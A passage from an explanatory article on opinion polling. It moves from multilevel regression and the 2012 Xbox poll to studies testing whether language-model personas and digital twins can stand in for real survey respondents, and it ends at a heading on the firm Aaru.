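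| Cell | Adults in the region | Respondents | Support among respondents | Estimate for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 20,000 | 700 | 40% | 40% |
| Younger women | 20,000 | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Older men | 28,000 | 190 | 30% | 30% |
| Older women | 32,000 | 10 | 80% | 60% |

In the raw poll, 40.5 percent favour the tax. Weighting each cell's average by its population raises this to 54 percent, but that figure depends heavily on ten older women, eight of whom are in favour. If one of them had answered differently, the result would have moved by 3.2 points.

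The multilevel model reduces this dependence. Among younger people, support is 20 points higher for women than for men. If the same gap held among older people, 50 percent of older women would support the tax. The model compromises between this 50 percent and the observed 80 percent, trusting the cell's own answers more when there are more of them. In a simple version, the cell's own average gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of respondents in the cell and *k* is larger when cells tend to follow the general pattern closely. With *k* at 20, the ten women's own answers get a weight of one third, and the estimate is (80 + 2 × 50)/3 = 60 percent. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. The larger cells would hardly change, so the table leaves them as they are. The regional estimate is now

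(20 × 40 + 20 × 60 + 28 × 30 + 32 × 60)/100 = 47.6 percent,

and the majority for the tax has disappeared.

### The Xbox poll

In 2012 researchers tried MRP on a very unrepresentative sample. For 45 days before the presidential election between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, anyone using Microsoft's Xbox console could answer a short daily poll. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues report 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters, and people under 30 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Romney, much as the *Literary Digest*'s postcards had pointed to one for Landon.

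The first time people took part, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Combining these categories produced 176,256 cells with about two respondents each, too few for cell averages alone to be useful. The researchers' model gave each category an adjustment, for example one for being a woman and another for living in Ohio, and added up those that applied to a cell. It kept an adjustment small when there was little evidence for it. The model could therefore estimate even a cell with no respondents. One regression estimated the chance that a person would support one of the two main candidates, and a second estimated the chance that such a supporter preferred Obama.

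Wang and colleagues based the weights on interviews with 101,638 voters leaving polling places in 2008, because the census survey that pollsters commonly use doesn't record party. They avoided the 2012 exit poll so that a pollster could, in principle, have made the same estimates during the campaign. They therefore had to assume that the 2012 electorate had the same make-up as the 2008 one.

The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result, closer than the average of conventional polls on Pollster.com. The average error across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points. Even for women over 65, who must have been rare on a gaming platform, the Xbox estimate of support for Obama was close to that of the 2012 exit poll, at 49.5 percent compared with 48.5 percent.

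The Xbox estimates were less accurate for some groups. They were more favourable to Obama than the exit poll by 7 points among white moderates and 5 points among white independents, but 2 points less favourable among conservative men. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the national estimate, so its error was much smaller than some subgroup errors. The exit poll is also a survey, so part of each gap may have been its own error.

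Wang and colleagues also forecast the election by adjusting the Xbox estimates for how polls in 2000, 2004 and 2008 had differed from the final results. The forecast gave Obama an 88 percent chance of winning, with a median of 312 electoral votes; he won 332. The earlier polls were conventional, and the cell weights came from a large exit poll, so the cheap Xbox sample still depended on expensive data that others had collected. Simulmatics had relied on the Roper archive in the same way.

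### Who answers within a cell

Like simpler weighting, MRP works only if the people who answer in each cell resemble the people in that cell who don't. In the tax example, suppose that older women who take online polls like the tax more than other older women do, and that only 45 percent of all older women support it. True support in the region is then 42.8 percent, but the model estimates 47.6 percent. Extra respondents of the same kind would increase the error. If a hundred older women answered and eighty were in favour, the model would give their answers more weight, and the regional estimate would rise to 52.4 percent. Borrowing strength from similar cells doesn't correct the error if those cells share it.

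Meng's formula for the error of a survey also applies inside each cell. If one person in 400 answers, opinion in the cell is evenly divided, and the correlation between answering and opinion is 0.01, the cell's average will be wrong by about 10 points. If 95 percent of the cell agree, the same correlation produces an error of about 4 points, because there is less disagreement for selective answering to distort. Such agreement within cells is probably a large part of why the Xbox poll succeeded. For instance, there can't have been many Romney supporters among liberal Democrats who had voted for Obama in 2008, so it mattered less which of them answered.

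Including party and past vote also helped correct for changes in who answered the polls. Polls in 2012 showed large swings, especially after the first presidential debate. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that the mix of people answering had changed more than voting intentions had. People may be less keen to take a poll when their candidate is having a bad week. Weighting by age and sex won't correct this, because a Democrat and a Republican of the same age and sex fall into the same cell. Adding party and past vote puts them in different cells.

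Most questions have no trait so closely tied to the answer. Education and race, for example, were not enough to correct the Household Pulse's vaccination figures in 2021. A pollster asking about a new tax or a vaccine can build as many cells as the data allow, but usually has no earlier vote on the same question to show how the people in each cell lean.

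## Language models answering as survey respondents

Multilevel regression can estimate opinion in a cell with few respondents, but only if some people have answered the question. A language model can produce an answer for any type of voter on any question, including one that no pollster has asked. In that respect it resembles the Simulmatics model of 1960, except that nobody writes the equations that turn a voter's traits into an answer. The model learns that connection from its training text, and only testing can show how well its answers match those of real people.

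### Backstories and probabilities

The political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues set out the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters around each presidential election. For each real respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory based on survey answers about details such as race, age, party, ideology and interest in politics. The text broke off partway through a sentence about whom the person had voted for, and GPT-3 had to complete it.

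A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose after one backstory it gives "Trump" a probability of 0.30 and "Clinton" 0.10, with the rest spread over words that name no candidate. The researcher ignores the other words and divides 0.30 by the two names' total of 0.40, which gives this persona a 75 percent chance of being a Trump voter. The researcher then averages these chances over all the personas to get an estimate for the electorate.

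Argyle and colleagues judged such samples by what they called algorithmic fidelity, meaning how well a model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a particular human group. They gave four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's traits from its answers. The answers should follow naturally from the persona's backstory. Finally, traits and opinions should be related in the synthetic sample as they are among real people.

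They tested the first criterion by having GPT-3 and real partisans list words describing Democrats and Republicans. Human judges thought people had written about 61 percent of GPT-3's lists and about 62 percent of the real ones. To test the last criterion, they removed one answer at a time from each backstory and had GPT-3 fill it in from the rest. Cramér's V measures how closely two sets of answers are associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the review in *AI-generated survey data*, it differed between the real and synthetic data by only 0.026 on average.

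The vote-choice results attracted the most attention:

| Election | Republican share among personas | Republican share among the real respondents | Correlation between individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have memorised the 2020 result. But as with Simulmatics, a high correlation did not guarantee an accurate total. The correlation was highest in 2020, yet that year also had the largest error in the overall Republican share, 6 points. Among the personas, that share rose by 4 points between 2016 and 2020, while among the real respondents it fell by 6.5.

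The backstories also made the task easier because they included party and ideology, and most American partisans vote for their party's candidate. GPT-3 did worst with pure independents, whose votes these traits don't reveal.

### Cost, speed and trial runs

One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Simulating respondents with a language model costs far less and avoids weeks of interviewing. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center compares this to the way campaigns already search social media for reactions to political news. Unlike a search of old posts, a model can answer a question nobody has raised before. A campaign can also ask it follow-up questions, or generate any number of simulated answers for a group too small for an ordinary poll to measure.

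Researchers have also proposed more modest uses. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) lists several, such as testing new survey questions and filling in for people who drop out of a long-running study. Simulated respondents also don't tire of a long questionnaire.

Testing draft questions is probably the best of these uses, because real people still answer the final version and the researcher doesn't have to trust the simulated percentages. When a simulated respondent misreads a question, the researcher may learn that the wording is ambiguous. If real people would have understood the question, the researcher has lost only a few minutes.

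For some organisations, the realistic alternative to a synthetic sample is no survey at all, or a cheap opt-in poll in which some respondents falsely claim to have been to the International Space Station. A synthetic sample can then be the better choice even if it is less accurate than a good random sample. But its users need some idea of how wrong it may be, and the evidence on that is less encouraging than the vote-choice results.

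### Good averages, too little disagreement

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, on opinions that party predicts less well than it predicts votes. They built personas from 7,530 people whom the ANES interviewed in 2016 and 2020. Each persona rated 16 groups, such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The model generated thirty ratings of each group per persona, or 3.6 million in total.

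The model ranked the groups in largely the same order as real Americans did, and each of its averages fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient test, since a standard deviation on these scales is roughly 20 points.

The model exaggerated partisan feelings within each party. Simulated Democrats gave warmer ratings to liberals and colder ratings to conservatives than real Democrats did, with differences of 10 to 20 points. Simulated Republicans, especially Black Republicans, were similarly extreme. The simulated answers also varied much less than real people's, so a reader of the synthetic survey would conclude that Americans were more hostile to the other side and more alike within their own than they are.

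Synthetic responses that vary too little can mislead researchers even when used only to plan a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many partisans to interview to detect that the gap between how warmly they rate their own party and the other party has grown since 2012. The number needed grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change. In the human data, the change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation was 31.4, a ratio of about 4. In the synthetic data, the change was 12.5 points and the standard deviation was 16.1, a ratio of about 1.3. For a 99 percent chance of detecting the change, the researcher would need 33 people based on the synthetic data but about 300 based on the human data. Interviewing only 33 real people would give about a 30 percent chance of detecting a 7.8-point change.

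Social scientists often care less about averages than about which traits go with which opinions. They might ask whether older people rate immigrants more coldly than younger people of the same party, income and education. A regression coefficient measures such a difference. Bisbee and colleagues calculated coefficients from both real and simulated answers, and 48 percent differed by more than chance would explain. In about a third of those cases, or around 15 percent of all the coefficients, the simulated answers reversed the direction of the relationship.

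They also ran the same prompt in April, June and July of 2023. The June answers differed little from April's. By July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings had become noticeably warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. Anyone treating the runs as a tracking poll would have mistaken the effect of the software change for a decline in hostility.

When the personas contained no political information, errors rose sharply for the parties and for other politically charged groups such as gays and lesbians. This limits how far the method can extend estimates like the one Wang and colleagues made from Xbox users, because personas built from census data lack party affiliation, the trait that improves accuracy most.

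Shor and colleagues note that later papers have generally cited this study as evidence that language models reproduce toplines well. That is a fair reading of one of its results, but the conditions were favourable, because the model had probably seen much discussion of American politics and of this survey. The model did worse when Bisbee and colleagues tried other questions and other countries.

### How a 60–40 split becomes unanimous

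A simple mechanism can produce much of this pattern. Suppose that 60 percent of younger adults in a town support a rent cap and the rest oppose it, and that a model has learned exactly those probabilities. A researcher asks the model to answer as each of a hundred young personas. About sixty will support the cap if the model picks each answer at random according to those probabilities, but all one hundred will if it always gives the most likely answer.

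The table applies the second rule to two questions in a town where younger and older people each make up half the adults.

| | Younger half | Older half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent cap, real support | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Rent cap, likeliest answers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Bus lane, real support | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Bus lane, likeliest answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the rent cap, the synthetic sample misses the topline by only 2.5 points because its errors of 40 points for the young and 45 for the old nearly cancel out. It shows the two groups in total opposition, when they actually differ by 15 points. On the bus lane, both groups lean the same way, so the errors don't cancel out and a modest majority becomes unanimous. The same fault therefore distorts the topline far more when the groups agree than when they are divided.

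Most systems fall somewhere between sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities and always choosing the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words. With two possible answers, a temperature of *T* raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*. If the model gives one answer a 60 percent probability and the other 40 percent, the odds are 1.5, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 the odds become 2.25, which gives the first answer 69 percent, and at 0.25 they become about 5, which gives it 84 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, its share approaches 100 percent. Argyle and colleagues avoided this distortion when they averaged the probabilities directly, but a user who asks a chatbot for one answer per persona may not.

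Setting the temperature to 1 solves the problem only if the model's probabilities are right, and further training can distort them. Developers usually turn a text predictor into a chatbot by training it on people's ratings of its answers, which favours answers the raters like. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect. The study gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys and compared their probabilities for each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. One of OpenAI's models with this extra training gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 percent, far higher than in any survey of the American public.

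Across topics, the typical gap between a model's answers and the public's was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models that hadn't been trained on ratings came closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while those that had came closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. All the models represented some groups badly, including people over 65 and the widowed. When Santurkar and colleagues prompted the models to answer as a member of a particular group, the match improved somewhat, but most of the gap remained.

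Naming a group in a prompt can introduce a further error, because text on the internet seldom states who wrote it. What a model associates with "a blind person" may come largely from sighted people writing about the blind. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) make this argument in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They compared the output of four models with answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members said about themselves. The answers were also less varied than people's, which the researchers call flattening. Using names common in a group instead of naming the group partly corrected the first problem, and a higher temperature partly corrected the second.

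Trying to predict individuals more accurately can make flattening worse. In the town's 60–40 group, answering "yes" for everybody is right for 60 people in 100. Drawing answers at random in the correct proportions is right for only 52 on average, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A developer who picks the method with more correct individual predictions will therefore choose the first, even though it reports unanimous support.

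### Party stereotypes and the order of a prompt

Bisbee and colleagues relied mainly on one model, while Shor and colleagues tested 18, from small ones that run on a personal computer to large commercial ones. Shor and colleagues compared the models' answers with a large academic survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. They covered a much wider range of policy issues and checked individual answers as well as overall results. Taken together, the models did better than guessing, and larger ones were generally better than smaller ones. The researchers still judged the errors too large for marketers or public officials to rely on the models, and newer models improved on older ones too slowly to suggest that the problem would soon disappear.

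Given a profile containing many facts about a person, the models mostly produced the position that people associate with that person's party, and the other facts made much less difference. This worked well for typical Democrats and Republicans, but accuracy fell substantially for people whose other traits are uncommon in their party, such as Black Republicans.

That finding undercuts one of the method's main attractions, the promise of data on small groups. A model can generate ten thousand answers from simulated Black Republicans, but if it mostly draws on a stereotype of Republicans, those answers contain little information about Black Republicans. A poll of forty real Black Republicans would have a margin of error of about 15 points, but readers would know it was imprecise.

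Shor and colleagues also changed the order in which the prompt listed a person's traits, for example by putting party before age, while keeping the facts and wording the same. The reordering alone could move the topline result by ten points or more, over three times the margin of error of a typical poll.

The order of questions can affect human respondents too, but the order in which a pollster lists someone's characteristics has no effect on that person's opinions. With a synthetic sample, the researcher has to pick an order, usually without a principled reason to prefer one. An order chosen because it best matches last year's poll may not work as well on this year's questions. Bisbee and colleagues found that a prompt's accuracy on one set of questions was a poor guide to its accuracy on others.

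The order of the answer options can also matter. Shor and colleagues cite 2023 work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who gave models questions from a US census survey and found that they tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers became close to uniformly random. Those models were older, but anyone offering a synthetic poll could easily run the same test and publish the result.

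### Tests on newer models

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published an important test of whether synthetic surveys could duplicate the results of high-quality polls of real people (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Smith and five colleagues used digital twins as synthetic respondents, each with a detailed profile of a person that contained more information than a typical persona. They included questions on current events and factual knowledge, and compared results from different AI models.

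The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The example of the rent cap and the bus lane shows the same two distortions, which appeared here in much newer models than Bisbee and colleagues had used.

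They also help explain how AI estimates can understate disagreement among the public while exaggerating the differences between groups. Pew Research Center cited studies that had found such understatement when it explained, in May 2026, why it does not use AI respondents in its published polls. Most disagreement in a real population is between people of the same age, race or education. A simulation that makes each group nearly unanimous removes that disagreement and leaves only the contrast between groups.

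Pew's results for Republicans fit the earlier finding that training on people's ratings moved models closer to the views of liberals. The errors for Black adults may come partly from reliance on party. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, but a model that answers for them as typical Democrats won't reflect how they differ from white Democrats, or the minority who aren't Democrats. Both explanations are uncertain, because other causes could produce the same errors.

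Verasight, a company that surveys real people, has published tests that indicate how large such errors can be. In *Synthetic Sampling Report*, Morris found that the average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes more of the results, which concern approval of Donald Trump and which party people wanted to vote for in Congress. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. About 3 percent of real respondents said "don't know", but the models almost never gave that answer. For Black respondents, the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points.

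The average error for demographic groups in that first test was about 8 points, although Verasight's later *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* puts the figure at 10. For the smallest groups, the error could reach 30 points.

Verasight repeated the exercise in 2026 with a system of digital twins called THESEUS. It came within about 2 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and on the congressional vote, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. The average error was 6.6 points in the overall results but 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, so some of the party errors must have cancelled out in the total.

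Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample, ten times as many respondents would cut the typical error by about two thirds. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help either, and some made the answers worse.

A company that sells human surveys stands to gain from such results, and Pew's reputation also rests on interviewing people. But Shor and colleagues are university researchers with no survey panel to sell, and they found the same weakness in small groups. The three sets of results together are harder to explain away than any one of them.

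The accurate results on Trump's approval have at least two possible explanations. Pollsters ask about it constantly, so the model's training data may include many published figures that it is repeating. Or the model may be successfully simulating voters on a question where party nearly determines the answer. If it is mostly repeating published polls, its success on familiar questions gives no reason to trust it on new ones, where people would most want a substitute for a poll. A good way to distinguish between the explanations would be to ask about something that sharply divides the parties but that no one has polled.

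Fuller descriptions of people could, in principle, fix the flattening. If the profiles of the town's younger adults included whatever separates the 60 percent who want a rent cap from the 40 percent who don't, the most likely answer would be right for each of them, and so would the total. Party explains much of the split in approval of a president. The split over a rent cap might depend on whether someone rents, owns a home or is a landlord. On many questions, researchers don't know which facts matter, and Pew's synthetic respondents made their errors even with detailed profiles.

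## Digital twins of particular people

When researchers don't know which facts about people determine their answers, they can build digital twins. They collect many facts about each real person and leave the model to pick out the relevant ones. A twin costs far more than a demographic persona because someone has to interview or survey the person first, but researchers can then compare the twin's answers with that person's own.

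### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known twins for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 Americans to match the population on traits such as age, race, region and education. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked about their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To make a twin, the researchers put a person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

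The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated all of this two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice and a twin's score should account for that. Normalised accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats. If a twin matches 68 percent of the answers of someone who repeats 80 percent of them, its score is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

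The interview twins' average score on the GSS was also 0.85. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology averaged 0.71, and twins based on a paragraph each person had written about themselves averaged 0.70.

A score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that uses no information about any particular person also scores quite well. In 2026 Park and colleagues reran the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared the twins' scores with the score from giving everyone the most common answer to each question. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first.

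| Method | GSS answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the most common answer to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

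Predictions from demographic facts were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, while using the interview closed half of the remaining gap. This is the strongest evidence that detailed data can correct some of the faults of demographic personas. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten GSS questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. In the economic games, which the interviews hardly touched on, no twin predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice did.

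In the original study, the human participants reproduced the results of four experiments out of five, and the interview twins reproduced the same four. Effect sizes among the twins correlated at 0.98 with those among people but were much larger. In an experiment on whether power reduces trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among interview twins. In the 2026 version, the best twins typically overestimated effects by a factor of five, and demographic twins by a factor of eight. Such twins might help a health ministry guess which of several messages will work best, although the evidence that they rank effects correctly comes from only five experiments. They would not help it guess how many people the message will persuade.

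### Five hundred questions and 164 outcomes

A group at Columbia University built twins from questionnaires instead of interviews, using data described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four sessions, averaging 2.4 hours in total. The questions included 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 testing knowledge and reasoning, and 34 on economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. The rest came from classic experiments on biases in judgment and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The last session repeated 88 questions, and people's agreement with their earlier answers was 82 percent. On questions the researchers had held back, the twins' agreement with people's answers was 72 percent, or 0.88 of people's agreement with themselves.

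Those questions came mostly from well-known experiments, and the model may have been trained on descriptions of them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Toubia, therefore tested the twins on newer material. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Each twin then answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

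Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Twins given all 500 answers, from two hours of questions, averaged 0.748, which is 0.014 more than the same model scored with no information about the person. The model scored 0.746 with only the 14 demographic facts, and random answers scored 0.629.

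The correlation across people between the twin's answer and the person's, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographic twins. A correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

### How a twin can be accurate and uninformative

Accuracy can be high while correlation is low if most people give similar answers. Suppose four people rate a planned tram line from 1 to 7, and two companies build twins of them.

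| | Real answer | Company A's twin | Company B's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Eli | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Farah | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Gus | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Accuracy | | 92% | 67% |
| Correlation with real answers | | 0 | 1 |

Company A's twins are off by half a point on average, on a scale that spans six points, so their accuracy is 92 percent. But they don't show who likes the tram more, and predicting 5.5 for everyone would be just as accurate. Company B's twins give answers that are two points too low for everyone, but they rank the four people correctly.

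A correlation can also make twins look more accurate than they are if researchers calculate it across questions instead of across people. Suppose everyone rates the tram 5 or 6 and a new parking charge 1 or 2. Any twin that gives typical answers will have a high correlation with its person across the two questions. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlation in the interview study was calculated across questions, so it isn't comparable with their 0.197.

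*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tests how much of the twins' accuracy comes from giving typical answers. In all four public datasets it used, including the Columbia group's and the 2016 election data of Argyle and colleagues, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than the language model, by 1 to 3 points out of 100. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that filled in personality questionnaires based on people's own writing. The models' answers often stayed close to the average, with a few exceptions, mainly from GPT-4.

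Much of the variation that the twins missed was stable, rather than inconsistency that nobody could predict. Ahn and colleagues checked this with the questions that the Columbia participants had answered twice. About 61 percent of the variation between people persisted from one occasion to the next, and the twins accounted for 5 percent. Most of the persistent part was specific to the question. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do but cilantro less, and a general description of that person reveals little about such tastes.

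The twins did better on ten questions about support for policies, where they captured about a quarter of the persistent differences between people that were specific to a question, compared with less than a hundredth on the other 29 questions. Fine-tuning (further training on people's real answers) made the twins' answers vary almost as much as people's in the 19 new studies. But it made them worse at predicting who differed from the average on which question, so a realistic spread of answers doesn't show that a model can predict what a particular person would answer.

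The comparison with the average is a little unfair to the twins, because nobody knows the average answer until some people have answered the question. Peng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training an ordinary statistical model on real answers to each new question. The model needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation. Even with 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the 500 questions may not capture much of what determines people's answers to the new ones.

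### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues list five ways in which the twins misrepresented people. One is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the real person's. Another is stereotyping, since twins given all 500 of a person's answers responded more like demographic twins than like that person. A third is representation bias, or differences in accuracy between groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

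The other two concern the content of the answers. One is ideological bias. Peng and colleagues report that the twins expressed more trust in other people and more favourable views of technology than their human counterparts did. For instance, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A government that polled the twins about rules for hiring software would probably underestimate public opposition to the software.

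Hyper-rationality means that the twins answered like unusually well-informed and logical people. They showed near-perfect knowledge where real people were often wrong, even though the model had each person's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also failed to show some common biases. In a newly designed experiment, the twins did not share people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. But they showed the same bias strongly in a famous experiment, probably because the model had learned the published result.

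In their 2026 version, Park and colleagues found these distortions in their demographic twins, which matched the answers of a model with no personal information 75 percent of the time and those of the real person 61 percent of the time. Twins with both interview and survey answers matched the model 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer data typically closed about half of the gap between demographic twins and real people. For example, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.57 among demographic twins, 0.38 among the richer twins and 0.26 among people, so even the richer twins would make the public look more ideologically divided than it is. The richer data didn't reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games at all.

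The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. GSS questions are about work, religion and long-held attitudes, which a life story or earlier survey often touches on. Many of the Columbia studies put people in unfamiliar situations, where a personality test has little relevance. So a twin seems to help when its data cover the subject of the new question, but it's hard to know in advance whether they do.

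Three of the researchers behind the interview twins founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people and has raised $100 million. They designed the study and collected its data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. The interviews are not public, which makes it harder for others to check the results.

### Tests in Taiwan and the Netherlands

Both American projects collected data specially for building twins. Two studies from 2026 used existing surveys instead, which would be a much cheaper source.

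In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's January 2024 election. Despite the title, all the answers came from this one survey. The researchers gave language models five demographic facts about a person and that person's answers to 28 questions, then asked them to predict the person's answers to 14 others. The best model predicted 52 percent of the answers exactly. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 47 percent of the time, and a statistical model trained on about 960 of the respondents was right 58 percent of the time.

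The language models did best, at 67 percent, on which party would most improve welfare, and worst, at 23 percent, on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The second question had eleven possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, but the statistical model still got 56 percent. As with American personas, the language models were most accurate where party largely determines the answer. Their prompt also included the real percentages for each answer to the questions they had to predict, which a pollster with a new question would not have.

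In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel of randomly selected households that answers surveys year after year. They built twins from people's answers before 2023 and tested them on 500 people's later answers. One of the models, GPT-5.4, matched 48 percent of answers with no information about the person, 51 percent with 34 background facts, and 53 percent when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers in full.

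That is a small gain for years of data, but the overall distribution of answers improved much more, with its distance from the real distribution shrinking by about two fifths on a standard measure. The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst for people with unusual views. Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups. Jia and colleagues did not compare people by education or income, where the Columbia group had found differences.

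### When only the total matters

Twins that predict individuals poorly may still be useful for estimating totals, as Company A's are for the tram line. The Dutch results give this some support, since the distributions improved while individual predictions improved only slightly.

Other evidence is less favourable. In the 19 Columbia studies, the twins' mean answer differed from people's by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, so polling the twins was about as accurate as polling eight to ten randomly chosen people. The best interview twins were off by 0.16 standard deviations, about as accurate as polling forty people. Pew's synthetic respondents, which also had detailed profiles, estimated public opinion poorly.

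Researchers interviewed more than a thousand people to build the interview twins, and could have asked any of them one more question directly. Twins are therefore worth building only if researchers have many later questions or can't reach the same people again. When researchers use twins to decide who belongs to which group, the totals for each group also depend on getting individuals right. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) warns that errors about individuals then reappear in the results for the population. When Jia and colleagues grouped people with similar answers, the groups they found among the twins were little like those among the real respondents.

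A pollster could instead use twins to make a real poll cheaper. The pollster interviews a small random sample, measures how far those people's answers differ from their twins', and corrects all the other twins' answers accordingly. Two interviews would be enough to show that Company B's twins are two points too low. The correction removes an error in the average, but the number of interviews it saves depends on the correlation *r* between twins and people. At best, with twins of a very large number of people, the number of interviews needed for a given precision falls by a fraction *r*². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 1,000 interviews to 750, but the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found would reduce them only to 960.

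In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on 12 behavioural studies rebuilt from the Columbia data. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer data did not reliably reduce the number of people the researchers would need to interview. By this standard, Company B's twins would save a pollster almost all of the interviews. Company A's would save none despite their perfect average, because a pollster who didn't already know the true figure would need just as many interviews to confirm it.

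## Synthetic polls in the news and in the 2026 US elections

Several companies now sell simulated opinion to campaigns, businesses and charities, and news outlets have reported some of their results. The best known is Aaru, a New York firm that three teenagers founded in March 2024. By December 2025 some investors had bought shares at a $1 billion valuation, although the firm's yearly revenue was under $10 million.

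### Aaru's agents and their record

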